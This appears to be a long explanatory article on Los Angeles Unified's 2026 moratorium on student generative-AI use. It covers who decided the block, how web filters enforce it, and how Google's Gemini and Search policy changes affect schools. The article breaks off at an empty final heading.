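# Los Angeles Unified's 2026 limits on student AI use and the district's record with education technology

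## What is Los Angeles Unified, and who runs it?

On 2 September 2026, officials of the Los Angeles Unified School District disclosed that they had blocked generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request, for every student on district-owned laptops and tablets. The disclosure, made at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI, surprised board members and parents, Dale (2026) reported for the local newsroom LAist. New York City, the only American district with more students, announced narrower limits the same day.

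Los Angeles Unified, or LAUSD, is the public school system for most of the city of Los Angeles and all or part of 25 other cities. It covers 710 square miles and has about 4.8 million residents, according to a fact sheet in LAUSD's *K-12 Teachers, Principal, Assistant Principals, and Non-School Based Administrators*, a staffing report for 2024-25. The fact sheet also lists nearly 75,000 employees as of mid-2023, including substitutes, and a 2023-24 general fund budget of $12.9 billion, about four-fifths of it from the state. The district is a separate local government, and the mayor of Los Angeles does not run it. New York's mayor, by contrast, controls that city's schools and announced their AI limits in person.

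### How many students does it have?

Published enrollment figures range from under 340,000 to about 565,000, mostly because they count different groups of students and partly because some sources still use old numbers.

News reports say the block affects 378,000 students, which is the district's projected enrolment for 2026-27. In an August back-to-school report, Dale (2026) gave that figure as the total from transitional kindergarten, a school year for four-year-olds, through 12th grade. It therefore includes everyone enrolled in the district's own schools, even young children who already have no access to screens until 2nd grade under the district's new screen-time policy (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Far fewer students lost access they had been allowed, because the previous policy permitted AI tools only for those aged 13 and over. Grades 9 to 12 had 116,507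 students in the district's 2023-24 projection, and many eighth-graders are also 13, so a fair guess is that a third of enrolled students lost permitted access.

The California Department of Education's *Largest & Smallest Public School Districts* gives a much higher number, 497,105 students for 2025-26. That is 104,451 more than the district's own count for that year, which LAist reported as 392,654. Charter schools account for all or nearly all of the gap. Independent organisations run these public schools with public money, and the state lists their students under the district where the schools operate. The state's table does not explain this, but its statewide total of 5,731,260 also appears in the department's *Fingertip Facts on Education in California*, with a note that it includes charter students. The district's 2023-24 fact sheet put independent charter enrolment at 108,702, close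 to the size of the gap. Independent charter schools generally buy their own computers and set their own rules for them, so the 378,000 figure excludes their students.

Counts above half a million are either older or broader. A district web page from LAUSD still gives "more than 520,000 students" without a breakdown. District schools and independent charters together came to 529,156 in the 2023-24 projection, so the page probably uses the same definition as the state and is a few years out of date. The reports of about 565,000 sit close to the grand total on the 2023-24 fact sheet, which was 563,083:

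| Group, 2023-24 projection | Students |
|---|---|
| District schools, transitional kindergarten to grade 12 | 420,454 |
| Independent charter schools | 108,702 |
| Adult education | 26,220 |
| Early education centres, state preschools and infant centres | 7,707 |
| **Total** | **563,083** |

The larger number includes adults in evening classes, so the difference between that total and the 378,000 does not mean that the block exempts a third of the district's schoolchildren.

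The lowest figure in the range is average daily attendance, which California uses to fund districts. The California Department of Education's *Local Control Funding Formula (LCFF) Statewide Fingertip Facts* (2026) puts it at about 338,700 students for Los Angeles Unified in 2025-26.

By any of these definitions, the district is shrinking. Enrolment in its own schools fell 4%, from 409,108 in 2024-25 to 392,654 a year later, and is projected to fall by nearly as much in 2026-27. District leaders blame part of the recent decline on immigration raids. Falling birth rates and the cost of living in Los Angeles have been reducing enrolment for longer. In LAist's interview *For the first time in a decade*, the current superintendent, Andrés Chait, recalled an enrolment of more than 700,000 and put the present figure at around 400,000, "depending on how you count students".

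### Who holds power?

Voters elect a seven-member Board of Education. Each member represents one part of the district and serves a four-year term, and three or four seats are up for election every even-numbered year, according to Ballotpedia's *Los Angeles Unified School District*. LAist's *LAUSD school board incumbents poised for victory in early 2026 primary results* (Dale, 2026) called it the most powerful elected school board in the country. All three incumbents on the 2026 ballot won outright in the June primary, so the same board that limited screen time in June now has to settle a policy on AI.

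Scott Schmerelson is the school board's president, and Rocío Rivas is its vice president. The other members are Sherlett Hendy Newbill, Nick Melvoin, Karla Griego, Kelly Gonez and Tanya Ortiz Franklin. Gonez chairs the three-member AI committee, which also includes Melvoin. The committee can only recommend policies, which the full board must then vote on.

The board sets policy, has the final say on money and appoints the superintendent, who runs the district from day to day. Under the superintendent are unelected senior administrators, including Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, and Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer. Administrators turn board policy into working rules, and board resolutions usually leave them considerable discretion. Blume reported that senior staff imposed the AI block on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote on screen time.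 The resolution itself set no limits on AI.

The Los Angeles County Office of Education supervises the finances of local districts, and it stepped in at Los Angeles Unified in July 2026, after the board approved new contracts with the district's largest unions. According to Dale's August report, the district had budgeted to spend $2 billion more than it would take in during the school year and projected that it would be $231 million short by November 2027. The county appointed a fiscal adviser, who cannot overrule the board or the superintendent, and asked for more detail on a plan to cut $3.6 billion over three years. If the district asked the state for an emergency loan, the board would lose its decision-making power, probably for years.

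### Superintendents since 2011

Eight people have led the district since the spring of 2011, two of them only as stand-ins.

| Superintendent | Took charge | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| John Deasy | April 2011 | Resigned in October 2014 |
| Ramon Cortines | October 2014 | Came back from retirement and left around the end of 2015 |
| Michelle King | January 2016 | Went on medical leave in September 2017 and did not return |
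| Vivian Ekchian | September 2017 | Stood in until the board hired a successor |
| Austin Beutner | May 2018 | Left in June 2021 |
| Megan Reilly | July 2021 | Served as interim superintendent until February 2022 |
| Alberto Carvalho | February 2022 | On paid leave from February 2026; resigned on 21 June 2026 |
| Andrés Chait | February 2026 (acting); 24 June 2026 (permanent) | In office |

In February 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's offices. Within two days, the board had voted unanimously to put him on paid leave and make Chait acting superintendent, according to LAist's *LAUSD board places superintendent on leave following federal searches*. The affidavit supporting the search warrant was sealed at the time. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Andrés Chait appointed new LAUSD superintendent following Alberto Carvalho resignation* (2026) linked the investigation to Carvalho's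 ties to AllHere, the startup that built the district's short-lived chatbot, Ed.

Chait rose through the district, unlike Beutner, a former investment banker and newspaper publisher, and Carvalho, who came from the Miami schools. He started in Los Angeles as a kindergarten teacher and over nearly thirty years became an assistant principal, principal, regional superintendent and chief of school operations, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAUSD names Andrés Chait as new superintendent after Carvalho's resignation* (2026). He had been the permanent superintendent for ten weeks when his staff disclosed the AI block.

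### Generative AI, web filters and one-to-one programmes

Generative AI produces something new in response to a request, such as an essay, a picture or a worked solution to an algebra problem. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of existing material, from which it learns statistical patterns. When a student types a question, the program uses those patterns to predict a likely answer, one small piece of text at a time. Blume contrasted this with software that only copies or sorts existing information. Examples of the older kind include a search engine that returns a list of links and a maths program that picks the next exercise from a fixed bank. Because a generative model predicts its answer and may not look anything up, the answer can be fluent but wrong. The model can also write a passable school essay, which is the use that first worried teachers.

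A web filter is software that controls which websites and apps a device can open. The company that sells the filter sorts sites into categories such as gambling, games or AI tools, and the district chooses which categories each group of users can open. A student who tries to open a blocked page sees a notice instead. Federal law requires filtering in schools that take certain internet subsidies, so American districts had filters long before chatbots existed. Los Angeles Unified uses a filter called Lightspeed on its Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops common in American schools, and a similar one on its tablets. The district can block a whole category of software by changing a setting.

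A one-to-one programme gives every student a laptop or tablet, replacing the older arrangement of a computer lab or a cart of laptops that teachers booked for a lesson. After buying the devices, the district has to repair them, replace them every few years, license software for them and keep enough wireless capacity in every classroom. Rules about district devices also cover much more of a child's schoolwork than when students shared a lab for a few hours a week, especially if the laptop goes home.

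### How the district buys technology

California law requires school districts to seek competitive bids for equipment above a dollar threshold that the state adjusts each year, and the contract normally goes to the lowest bidder able to do the job. Because the cheapest computers and software may be poor, the law lets districts issue a request for proposals instead. The district describes what it needs, and staff score companies' offers on quality and support as well as price. A district can also buy on the terms of a contract that another public agency has already put out to bid, which purchasing officers call piggybacking.

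The board then votes on large contracts in a public meeting. Staff can sign smaller ones under authority the board has delegated, and the board ratifies them afterwards. Board members depend heavily on what staff tell them about the product, the rival bids and the eventual cost.

A district can pay for devices from its annual budget or with bonds. A school bond is a loan from investors that local property owners repay through their taxes, often over decades. Most school bonds in California need approval from 55% of voters, and the district must appoint a citizens' committee to monitor the spending. Los Angeles voters approved the district's latest bond, for $9 billion, in November 2024. Districts can use bond money to build, repair, furnish and equip schools but not to pay teachers, so a district can plan layoffs and buy equipment in the same year. Critics object when a district uses bonds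 for tablets, because they wear out long before taxpayers finish paying for them.

All of these checks apply to spending. Blocking software costs almost nothing, so staff can do it without bringing a contract to the board. A vendor can also add an AI feature to a product the district already licenses without a board vote, because the district isn't making a new purchase.

### Timeline

The entries on ChatGPT follow Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

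- **2013:** The district begins buying iPads under a plan to give one to every student.
- **December 2022:** The district blocks ChatGPT, weeks after its release.
- **August 2023:** Carvalho says that the district is looking into a more permissive policy.
- **March 2024:** The district launches Ed, its own AI chatbot, and withdraws it within months.
- **February 2026:** The FBI searches Carvalho's home and district offices, and Chait takes over as acting superintendent.
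- **June 2026:** The board limits classroom screen time and creates the AI committee; Carvalho resigns and Chait succeeds him.
- **12 August 2026:** The school year begins.
- **2 September 2026:** Officials disclose the block on student use of generative AI.
- **7 April 2027:** The AI committee holds the last of its scheduled meetings.

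## What did the district restrict in September 2026, and who decided?

Los Angeles Unified has barred students in all grades from using generative AI on district laptops and tablets during the 2026-27 school year. Senior staff described the block to the school board's AI committee on the morning of 2 September, and a spokesperson confirmed it in an email to the trade publication K-12 Dive late that day. Teachers can still use AI on district devices. The moratorium does not cover students' own phones and computers, and Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, said the district had no policy yet on what students may do with those.

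The block's end date is less clear. The spokesperson said it would last for the school year, but also that it was in place while the district reviewed classroom uses and safeguards. In Blume's account of the meeting, staff told the committee that generative AI would be unavailable "until further notice". The district did not commit in either statement to lifting the block when the school year ends.

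### The earlier rule

Until this year, students aged 13 and over could use generative AI at school if they first completed lessons in "digital citizenship", meaning safe and responsible behavior online, and reviewed the district's responsible use policy. They could then use AI tools that the district had approved, the spokesperson told K-12 Dive. A teacher also had to direct the work, according to Dale in *How will LAUSD students use AI?*, which LAist published just before the committee first met.

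High-school students lost the most under the moratorium, which covers every generative AI tool, including those the district had approved for them. Teachers can presumably still demonstrate these tools in class, but students can't use them on district laptops.

### Written policy and exceptions

The district does not appear to have published the moratorium as a written policy. Its terms come from what staff told the committee, from interviews and from the spokesperson's email. LAUSD has published guidelines for the screen-time policy and plans to revise them as research, technology and feedback change.

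The district has not announced any exceptions to its AI limits for students. The screen-time policy has several, and the most important one lets students with disabilities use a device for as long as they need to. This entitlement comes from either an Individualized Education Program, the legally binding plan for a child in special education, or a 504 plan, which lists adjustments for a disabled child who doesn't need special education. But the exception covers time on a device, not which software the filter allows. Some reading and writing aids now include generative AI. If a student's plan named one, the district would probably have to unblock it for that student or supply something equivalent, and staff have not explained how they would do so.

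Computer science classes are exempt from the time limits because they depend on computers, but the district has announced no exemption for them from the AI block. Sadaqatmal told LAist that the district would be "adaptive as needed", which leaves room for exceptions later.

### The parents' campaign

The moratorium grew out of a dispute about screens in general. Lila Byock, a district parent, founded Schools Beyond Screens, a group of parents and teachers that wants less technology in classrooms. By the spring of 2026, its members had been pressing the district for more than a year, according to the Education Week report *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026). They argued that too much screen time was harming students' schoolwork and their physical and mental health.

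Other Los Angeles parents were running narrower campaigns. One, Alisha Mernick, helped families at her son's elementary school withdraw their children from i-Ready, a maths and reading app with gamelike features. The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026) described the city as a centre of such efforts over the previous year.

AI was part of the argument by April, when Sandra Martinez Roe, a member of Schools Beyond Screens with a child in 4th grade, told Langreo and Prothero that generative AI in schools was one of her biggest concerns. She considered it unregulated and poorly vetted, and wanted the district to spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants instead.

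### The vote in April

On 21 April 2026, the board approved a resolution by Nick Melvoin that ordered staff to write a screen-time policy for the coming school year. Melvoin argued that schools had set aside their limits on screen time during the pandemic, when devices were the only way to reach students, and never restored them. The board had already banned mobile phones during the school day in 2024.

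The resolution required staff to set a maximum for each grade and to end the use of student devices up to 1st grade. Students would no longer be able to browse YouTube and other streaming services on their own. K-12 Dive reported that the resolution encouraged schools to replace one-to-one devices with laptop carts or computer labs in grades 2 to 5, and set a June deadline for the board to approve the finished policy. Staff also had to review all the district's classroom technology contracts and publish a report on them, according to the district's press release, *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin’s Resolution*.

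The board voted 6-0 with one recusal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* (2026). The recused member was almost certainly Scott Schmerelson, the board's president. Four other members had co-sponsored Melvoin's resolution, and Sherlett Hendy Newbill supported it but questioned the timeline, as The Educator's Room reported. Schmerelson recused himself from the second vote, in June, because he owns stock in Google.

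The board put off addressing AI. In the press release, Kelly Gonez welcomed the limits and said she looked forward to "continued conversations on artificial intelligence".

### The screen-time policy

Staff brought a draft to the board on 19 May. It set firm limits for elementary schools but only recommended ranges for older students, who move between teachers during the day. Melvoin doubted that the ranges would work, because several teachers might each need the same student to use a computer on the same day. The board adopted the policy on 23 June, after Melvoin won an amendment that lowered the limits for several grades and divided the time by subject from 6th grade up.

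The table compares the draft described in the Miami Herald's *Screens would be banned until 2nd grade under draft LAUSD plan* with the final limits Dale and Yu (2026) reported for LAist.

| Grades | Draft, 19 May | Final policy, 23 June | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1st | No screens | No screens | August 2026 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 20 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week, including homework | November 2026 |
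| 4th and 5th | 30 minutes a day | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week, including homework | November 2026 |
| 6th to 8th | 60 to 120 minutes a day, recommended | 60 minutes a week in each subject and no more than 360 in total, including homework | January 2027 |
| 9th to 12th | 90 to 180 minutes a day, recommended | 90 minutes a week in each subject and no more than 600 in total | January 2027 |

The top of the draft's range would have allowed middle-school students 600 minutes of screen time in a five-day week and high-school students 900. The final policy cut those figures to 360 and 600.

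Besides the exception for disabilities, the limits do not apply to district and state tests, to students in the district's virtual academy or to subjects that rely heavily on computers, such as graphic design. The policy also blocks streaming services and any gaming platform the district hasn't approved. Elementary and middle schools must not allow devices at lunch or recess, except for approved work. Parents can refuse a take-home device, but a student of any age can still borrow one.

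Six members voted in favour, including Rocío Rivas, the board's vice president. But Rivas warned that schools might count minutes instead of looking at what students had learned, and thought the limits could discourage teachers from doing multimedia projects. Richard Culatta, head of the education technology association ISTE+ASCD, had made a similar objection in April, arguing that the quality of screen use matters more than the amount.

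Poorer families worried instead about losing access to technology. Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother whose family shares one computer at home, told the board that she didn't want the children to lose tools that helped them learn. District officials also cautioned that the policy could set back efforts to give the neediest students access. But the district's research office pointed out that access alone does not improve results, and that families differ in how closely they can supervise a child with a laptop.

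District staff expected to spend up to $4.25 million on laptop carts and another $1 million a year on software to track screen time and block content. They had gathered comments from nearly 19,000 people since May. The most common concerns were attention and focus, mental health, online safety and privacy. Officials did not list AI among the main concerns.

Schools Beyond Screens raised the issue of AI at the June meeting, where Byock and other parents called for lower limits and for a moratorium on AI until the board had better guidance. The board set no limits on AI and instead created a temporary Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee to recommend a policy.

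### From limits on screen time to a block on AI

Sometime before 2 September, senior administrators blocked generative AI for all students on their own authority. They have not given an exact date, but Gonez said at the committee that the rule was different "this school year", which suggests it changed around the start of classes on 12 August.

Los Angeles Unified's block was already running when staff told the committee about it, according to Blume and Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. It was therefore not a reaction to New York City's announcement of its own restrictions, though both districts may have been responding to similar pressure from parents. Some coverage gave the impression that Los Angeles acted on the day of the meeting. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), for example, reported that the district imposed its moratorium hours after New York's announcement.

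Like Blume, EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) described the moratorium as an effort to comply with the screen-time policy. The spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the district needed time to review safeguards and classroom uses. Sadaqatmal gave LAist a third reason, saying that AI was an emerging technology and the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decisions.

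The screen-time policy did not require the block. Nearly all the students who had permission to use AI were in grades 7 to 12, and their time limits do not start until January 2027. Even then, a cap on minutes won't determine which software students use.

The staff's reading of the vote is still defensible. The board had clearly asked for less student technology, and the policy bans some content outright, notably streaming and unapproved games. Administrators who had to write rules for a new school year could have seen AI as another thing to ban. They also knew that the committee would not finish its work for months, and they may have preferred to be cautious until then.

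But the board had considered AI in June and chosen to refer the issue to a committee. Gonez took this to mean that the age-13 rule would stay in force until the committee had reported and the board had voted. Because staff blocked AI before that vote, a deadlock on the board would now leave older students without access unless staff decide otherwise. Under the earlier rule, they would have kept access to approved tools.

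The district enforces the AI block more strictly than the time limits that the board actually approved. A web filter stops students who try to open an AI tool. Software records how long students spend on their devices but does not shut a device off when they reach the limit, according to LAist's *The school year begins in LA with one big change*, a story republished from NPR. The district plans to study the data at the end of the year and adjust the rules.

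Blume attributed the decision to senior administrators, and Superintendent Andrés Chait's role in it is unclear. The district's leadership had changed over the summer. Chait became permanent superintendent the day after the June vote. Frances Baez had presented the draft screen-time policy in May as chief academic officer, but by August Sadaqatmal held that post and was in charge of carrying out the policy. The turnover may help explain why nobody told the board about the block, although no one involved has given that reason.

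Teachers were complaining of poor communication before the AI block became public. In August, Armaghan Khan, a middle-school science teacher who did about three-quarters of his classwork on screens, told NPR that he had received too little guidance on the new limits. His students learned about forces from simulated car crashes, partly because the school had a laboratory but no budget to run it. Sadaqatmal acknowledged that the rollout was imperfect and asked teachers to treat this as a transition year.

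### The committee's first meeting

The AI committee first met on the morning of 2 September. Gonez, its chair, attended with the other two members, Melvoin and Tanya Ortiz Franklin. Shortly before the meeting, Gonez told LAist that the committee should protect students' health and development while preparing them for life after school. LAist was still reporting the age-13 rule as the district's current policy.

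District leaders had come to present on AI in education. During the meeting, Sadaqatmal and Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, told members that students could no longer use generative AI on any district device. Le added that the district could track students' AI use on their own devices if they were logged in to a school account.

Gonez said that even as a board member she had expected the previous year's policy to apply. Melvoin concluded from the faces in the room that few people there had known of the change either, including parents who worked for the district. He told staff that if this was the policy, they should publicise it.

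Melvoin was also uneasy about how the decision had been made, though he did not object to the restriction itself. "That didn't really come from the board," he said, adding that he was of two minds. Gonez told LAist that she substantially agreed with the restriction, although she did not necessarily expect the pause to be permanent. She thought it would give the committee time to work out a policy.

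Mills Rodrigo wrote that the moratorium had surprised "even school district officials". Those officials were elected board members, and the staff who answer to them had made the decision. Gonez and Melvoin accepted it, so the board got a restriction that many parents wanted without having to vote for it. As a result, no elected official has had to defend the block in a public debate or explain why it should cover 17-year-olds as well as 13-year-olds.

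Ortiz Franklin's comments suggest that the committee will look beyond restrictions. She hoped for useful applications of AI, such as a tool to help parents find and understand district budget information. The committee is considering how teachers and schools use AI, as well as how students do.

Members of Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium and revised their speeches at the podium. Martinez Roe began by asking the district to act, then corrected herself and thanked it. Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, set aside her prepared statement, said the district had "made history again" and suggested that the group's work might be done. In a statement the same day, Byock said the moratoriums in Los Angeles and New York showed that people could take back public schools from corporate influence.

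It is hard to judge how much credit the group deserves for the block. It had campaigned for the screen-time policy that staff cited as their reason for blocking AI, and it had asked the board for an AI moratorium in June, so it fairly clearly had an indirect influence on the decision. But its leaders learned of the block when everyone else did, so they are unlikely to have negotiated it with staff. Lee thanked officials for listening to the evidence, but staff did not say that parents' demands had persuaded them.

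Before the meeting, the group's deputy director, Anya Meksin, had also asked for more than a block. She told LAist that the district should discard its AI policy completely and start again by asking what benefit these tools have in education. The moratorium suspends students' use of AI but does not resolve that question.

### What has happened since September

The committee's second meeting, scheduled for 21 October, seems to have drawn much less attention than the first. In November, the district announced plans to survey parents, students and staff on how it should use AI (Yu, 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*). The district had consulted people about screen time before putting a policy to a vote and phasing it in over several months, but students had already lost access to AI when it set out to ask families for their views. The survey can still affect what the district does next,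 but parents and students will compare any new proposal with a ban instead of with the age-13 rule.

The same month, the district said it was reviewing new Google terms that would require schools to opt in to AI to keep using Google's search engine (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Staff could have to make another decision about AI before the committee has finished.

The committee's third meeting is due on 9 December 2026, with three more on 20 January, 3 March and 7 April 2027. Time limits on laptops begin in January for middle and high schools, so the students who have lost access to AI will also have less laptop time while the committee discusses what to let them do.

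The committee must send its recommendations to the board by the end of the 2026-27 school year. Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, described them as recommendations for future years, which suggests older students are unlikely to regain access before autumn 2027. Staff could relax the block sooner, since they imposed it without a vote. If the board votes on a new policy, Schmerelson may have to recuse himself again, because Google makes one of the main AI products for schools. That would leave the decision to the six members who approved the limits on screen time.

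## How is the block enforced, and what does it leave open?

Los Angeles Unified enforces the moratorium mainly through the web filter on its students' devices. The filter can block ChatGPT and other products made mainly to generate text or images. It is less effective against AI features inside software that schools use for other purposes, and it has no effect on a phone or laptop where a student uses a personal account.

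### The filter and the firewall

Lightspeed stops students from opening any website or app in its AI category on a district Chromebook, Dale reported from the September committee meeting. This kind of filter checks each address against a list of categorised sites before the page loads. The filter company maintains the list, so district staff don't have to find and name every new chatbot.

School networks normally have a firewall as well, which inspects traffic between the building and the internet and can block connections to particular addresses. A firewall covers any device on the school's Wi-Fi, including a student's own phone, but only until the device leaves the building or switches to mobile data. School filters usually run on the device or in its browser, so a Chromebook should stay under the same rules at home. Staff attributed the AI block to the filter, which suggests that the firewall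 is at most a backup.

Mistakes in the filter company's list can leave an AI tool open. If the company has classed a new homework site that answers questions with a chatbot as an ordinary education site, students can use it until the company corrects the entry or district staff block the address themselves. Students often find such gaps before staff do. In 2013, they got around the filters on the district's new iPads within weeks.

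The opposite mistake is blocking a harmless page. If the filter company puts a coding tutorial or a museum's page about computer art in the AI category, every student in the district loses access to it at once. Normally a teacher would report the page and a technician would make an exception. Los Angeles Unified does not appear to have announced how teachers can ask for a correction or how long one takes.

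### What the filter records

Lightspeed also logs how long students spend on their devices and in each app. Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, said it could do this "to the second". In September, the district planned to show the figures to teachers, to the board and to families through its Parent Portal app.

The district needs these figures to check its limits on screen time, but they are a poor measure of AI use. An hour in a design program looks the same in a time log whether the student arranged the pictures by hand or asked the program to generate them. The log also doesn't record what students do on a phone with a personal account. If the data show almost no AI use at the end of the year, that will be good evidence that the filter worked on district devices, but it won't show whether students used AI less overall.

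### Personal devices and homework

The district has no technical way to stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices. But Dale says the block does apply if a student signs in to a district profile on a personal device.

This probably works because the Chrome browser lets a school apply settings and add-ons to an account as well as to a device. When a student adds the school account to Chrome on a family computer, the browser creates a separate profile with the school's settings. The student can avoid the block by switching to another profile or browser. Mobile browsers generally don't run the same add-ons, so the filter is less certain to work when a student uses a school account on a phone.

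The table combines what officials have described with how school networks usually work.

| Where the student opens a chatbot | What applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| District Chromebook or tablet, at school or at home | The filter on the device | Blocked |
| Family computer, district profile | The filter settings attached to the profile | Blocked |
| Family computer, personal profile | No district control | Open |
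| Student's own phone on school Wi-Fi | The ban on phones during the school day, and perhaps the firewall | Depends on the network |
| Student's own phone on mobile data, after school | No district control | Open |

Homework is the largest gap. If a student drafts an essay with ChatGPT at home, the moratorium gives teachers no new grounds to object, so they must rely on their own class rules and the school's rules about cheating. The moratorium also affects families unequally, because a student whose only computer is a district Chromebook has lost AI for homework, while a classmate with a personal laptop has not.

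Smartphones narrow that difference, at least for teenagers. Michael Martin, the principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, that keeps Google's Gemini chatbot turned off, told Jiang that nearly all of the school's students could already reach it on their phones (*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, 2026). Phone ownership is probably similar among high-school students in Los Angeles and much lower among young children.

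### AI inside other software

A filter that allows or blocks whole sites can't easily separate one feature from the rest of a product. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who studies AI's effects on learning, told Klein for *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that it would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to switch off generative AI across whole schools.

Canva and PowerPoint, for example, have generative features that help students with the pictures and layout of a presentation. These features often share a web address with the ordinary tools for arranging text and images, so blocking the site also takes away a program students use for posters and slides. Students may keep an image generator if the district allows the site. The usual solution is a setting inside the product that turns off only the AI, which some companies offer to school administrators. Staff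 then have to find that setting in every product they license and check after each update that it still works.

Translation and read-aloud tools are harder to handle because a generative model may produce the translation or audio the student needs. A child who is learning English and reads a science worksheet in Spanish can't turn off the model and keep the translation. Taken literally, a ban on software that produces new text on request would cover the translated worksheet, though it is hard to believe anyone in Los Angeles intended this.

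Even predictive text, which suggests the next word of an email, is now hard to classify. It used to rely on simpler prediction, but some versions now use generative AI, and a teacher looking at the screen could not tell which was running. Lee expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which a parent or teacher questions a tool the district did not have in mind when it wrote its rule.

Kelly Clancy, a New York City parent who leads a group called Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, called the conclusion that districts should therefore not try "a lazy argument" and said that restrictions could push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, also thinks districts can turn off the most problematic student-facing AI, but would rather see individual schools or communities decide than a district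 as large as Los Angeles.

Lee and Clancy disagree less than they seem to. Lee doubts that a district can remove every trace of generative AI, while Clancy's argument only requires removing enough to make a difference. Lee guesses that districts announcing a ban mostly mean chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a maths problem. A filter can block most of those. Clancy's other claim, that pressure from schools changes products, is more open to doubt, and Google's decisions since August are the best test of it so far.

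### Google Classroom and Gemini

Google supplies much of the software American students use. It makes the operating system for Chromebooks, the most widely used student laptops. Teachers assign and collect work through Google Classroom, which Google says is used by more than 150 million students and teachers worldwide.

In August 2026, Google opened a Gemini tab to students of all ages in Classroom, the program where they did their assignments. The chatbot had previously been on by default there only for those 18 and over. Students could use the tab to turn course materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, get help with maths and writing, and generate images. Some younger students already had limited access to Gemini through their school accounts, although some coverage suggested that this was the first time Google had let children use it.

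The change applied only to districts that had already given students access to the Gemini app or to Gemini Notebook, a related study tool. It is unclear whether Los Angeles had approved Gemini for its older students. If it had, the tab could have appeared on their Classroom pages in the same month that classes began, and staff would have had to turn it off in the district's Google settings. Those settings apply on any device where a student signs in with a school account, including a phone.

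Google had announced the plan in June and argued that schools had time to prepare and could turn Gemini off whenever they wanted. But several administrators learned of the change only after it had happened, according to Torney's article for Common Sense Media, *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Common Sense Media had rated the school version of Gemini a high risk for children. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that districts normally take time to weigh a new feature before adopting it, but had to decide on this one almost at once.

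Google's rivals were more cautious. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school pupils, and a district can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over. OpenAI excludes students from its free workspace for teachers and offers teenagers ChatGPT through personal accounts. Anthropic bars minors from using its chatbot, Claude.

### AI summaries in search

A district that turned Gemini off still had AI in its search results. Google shows an AI Overview, a generated summary, above the links and offers AI Mode, where students can ask questions and get generated answers. As of August, neither administrators nor parents could turn these features off, according to Torney. A filter that blocks web addresses can't remove the summary, because the summary is on the same page as the links. To remove it, the district would have had to block Google Search altogether.

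In September, Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries. Klein pointed out that students can't easily "unsee" an answer at the top of the page. The instruction was also nearly impossible to enforce, since students can read a summary without clicking on anything. About three-quarters of American teens and tweens use or interact with AI summaries, according to Common Sense Media research cited in LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

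For about the first ten weeks of the moratorium, students in every grade with access to a search engine could read AI-written answers to their homework questions on district laptops. This was a much larger gap than Canva or predictive text, and the district could not close it with the category block.

### Google's new terms for search

On 3 November, Google announced that it would change how schools control its AI products. *Designing responsible AI for learning*, a blog post by Chris Phillips, the company's vice president for education, describes the new approach, which covers Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search (Phillips, 2026). Students' school accounts won't have these products until an administrator switches them on, as Schwartz reported in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026).

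Administrators will be able to turn each product on or off separately, so a district can refuse Gemini and keep Google Search, as Google confirmed in a later post on X. But Google offers no version of Search without AI Overview and AI Mode. A district that wants neither has to leave Search off, and its students will see a message that Search is unavailable.

The new switches do not cover Google Docs, Chromebooks or Classroom itself, so a school could presumably turn off the four products they do cover and keep the rest. *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026), however, reported for the Associated Press that schools could not turn AI off altogether and still use Google's products. Because the switches are off by default, a district that does nothing will also lose Google Search, even if it has no objection to AI.

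The change had not taken effect by early December. LA School Report said it would start in January 2027, and Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026) cited a New York Times report that it would start in early 2027. Google did not name a day in its post but promised schools more details in the coming months.

In its defence, Google says it is giving schools the control they asked for. Phillips told the Times that search and AI are "deeply integrated", and said in a briefing that a school that simply wants AI off can choose not to have Search. Google also plans to make Search more useful for learning with a feature called Guided Learning. When a student pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report, the feature will take the student through it in steps instead of supplying the answer. Google said it would begin testing this in selected American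 schools in November.

Guided Learning may reduce copying, but it is itself generative AI, so it does not help a district that wants students to do without the technology for a year. The claim about integration is also weaker than it sounds. Fairfax County in Virginia has built browser plug-ins that remove the AI summaries from students' search results, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. Google may well use AI throughout its search engine, including to rank the links, but it could presumably offer a setting that hides the summaries too, so its refusal looks more like a product choice than a technical limit.

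Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using a search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, urged schools to turn off both Google's AI and its search engine and find a more private alternative. Lila Byock of Schools Beyond Screens called the decision "bullying".

The evidence for Clancy's argument that restrictions change products is mixed. Google switched Gemini on for many students in August and, after an outcry, agreed in November to leave it off unless schools ask for it. Google conceded less on search, where it is much harder to replace, and schools can refuse the AI summaries only by giving up the search engine.

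### How Los Angeles has responded

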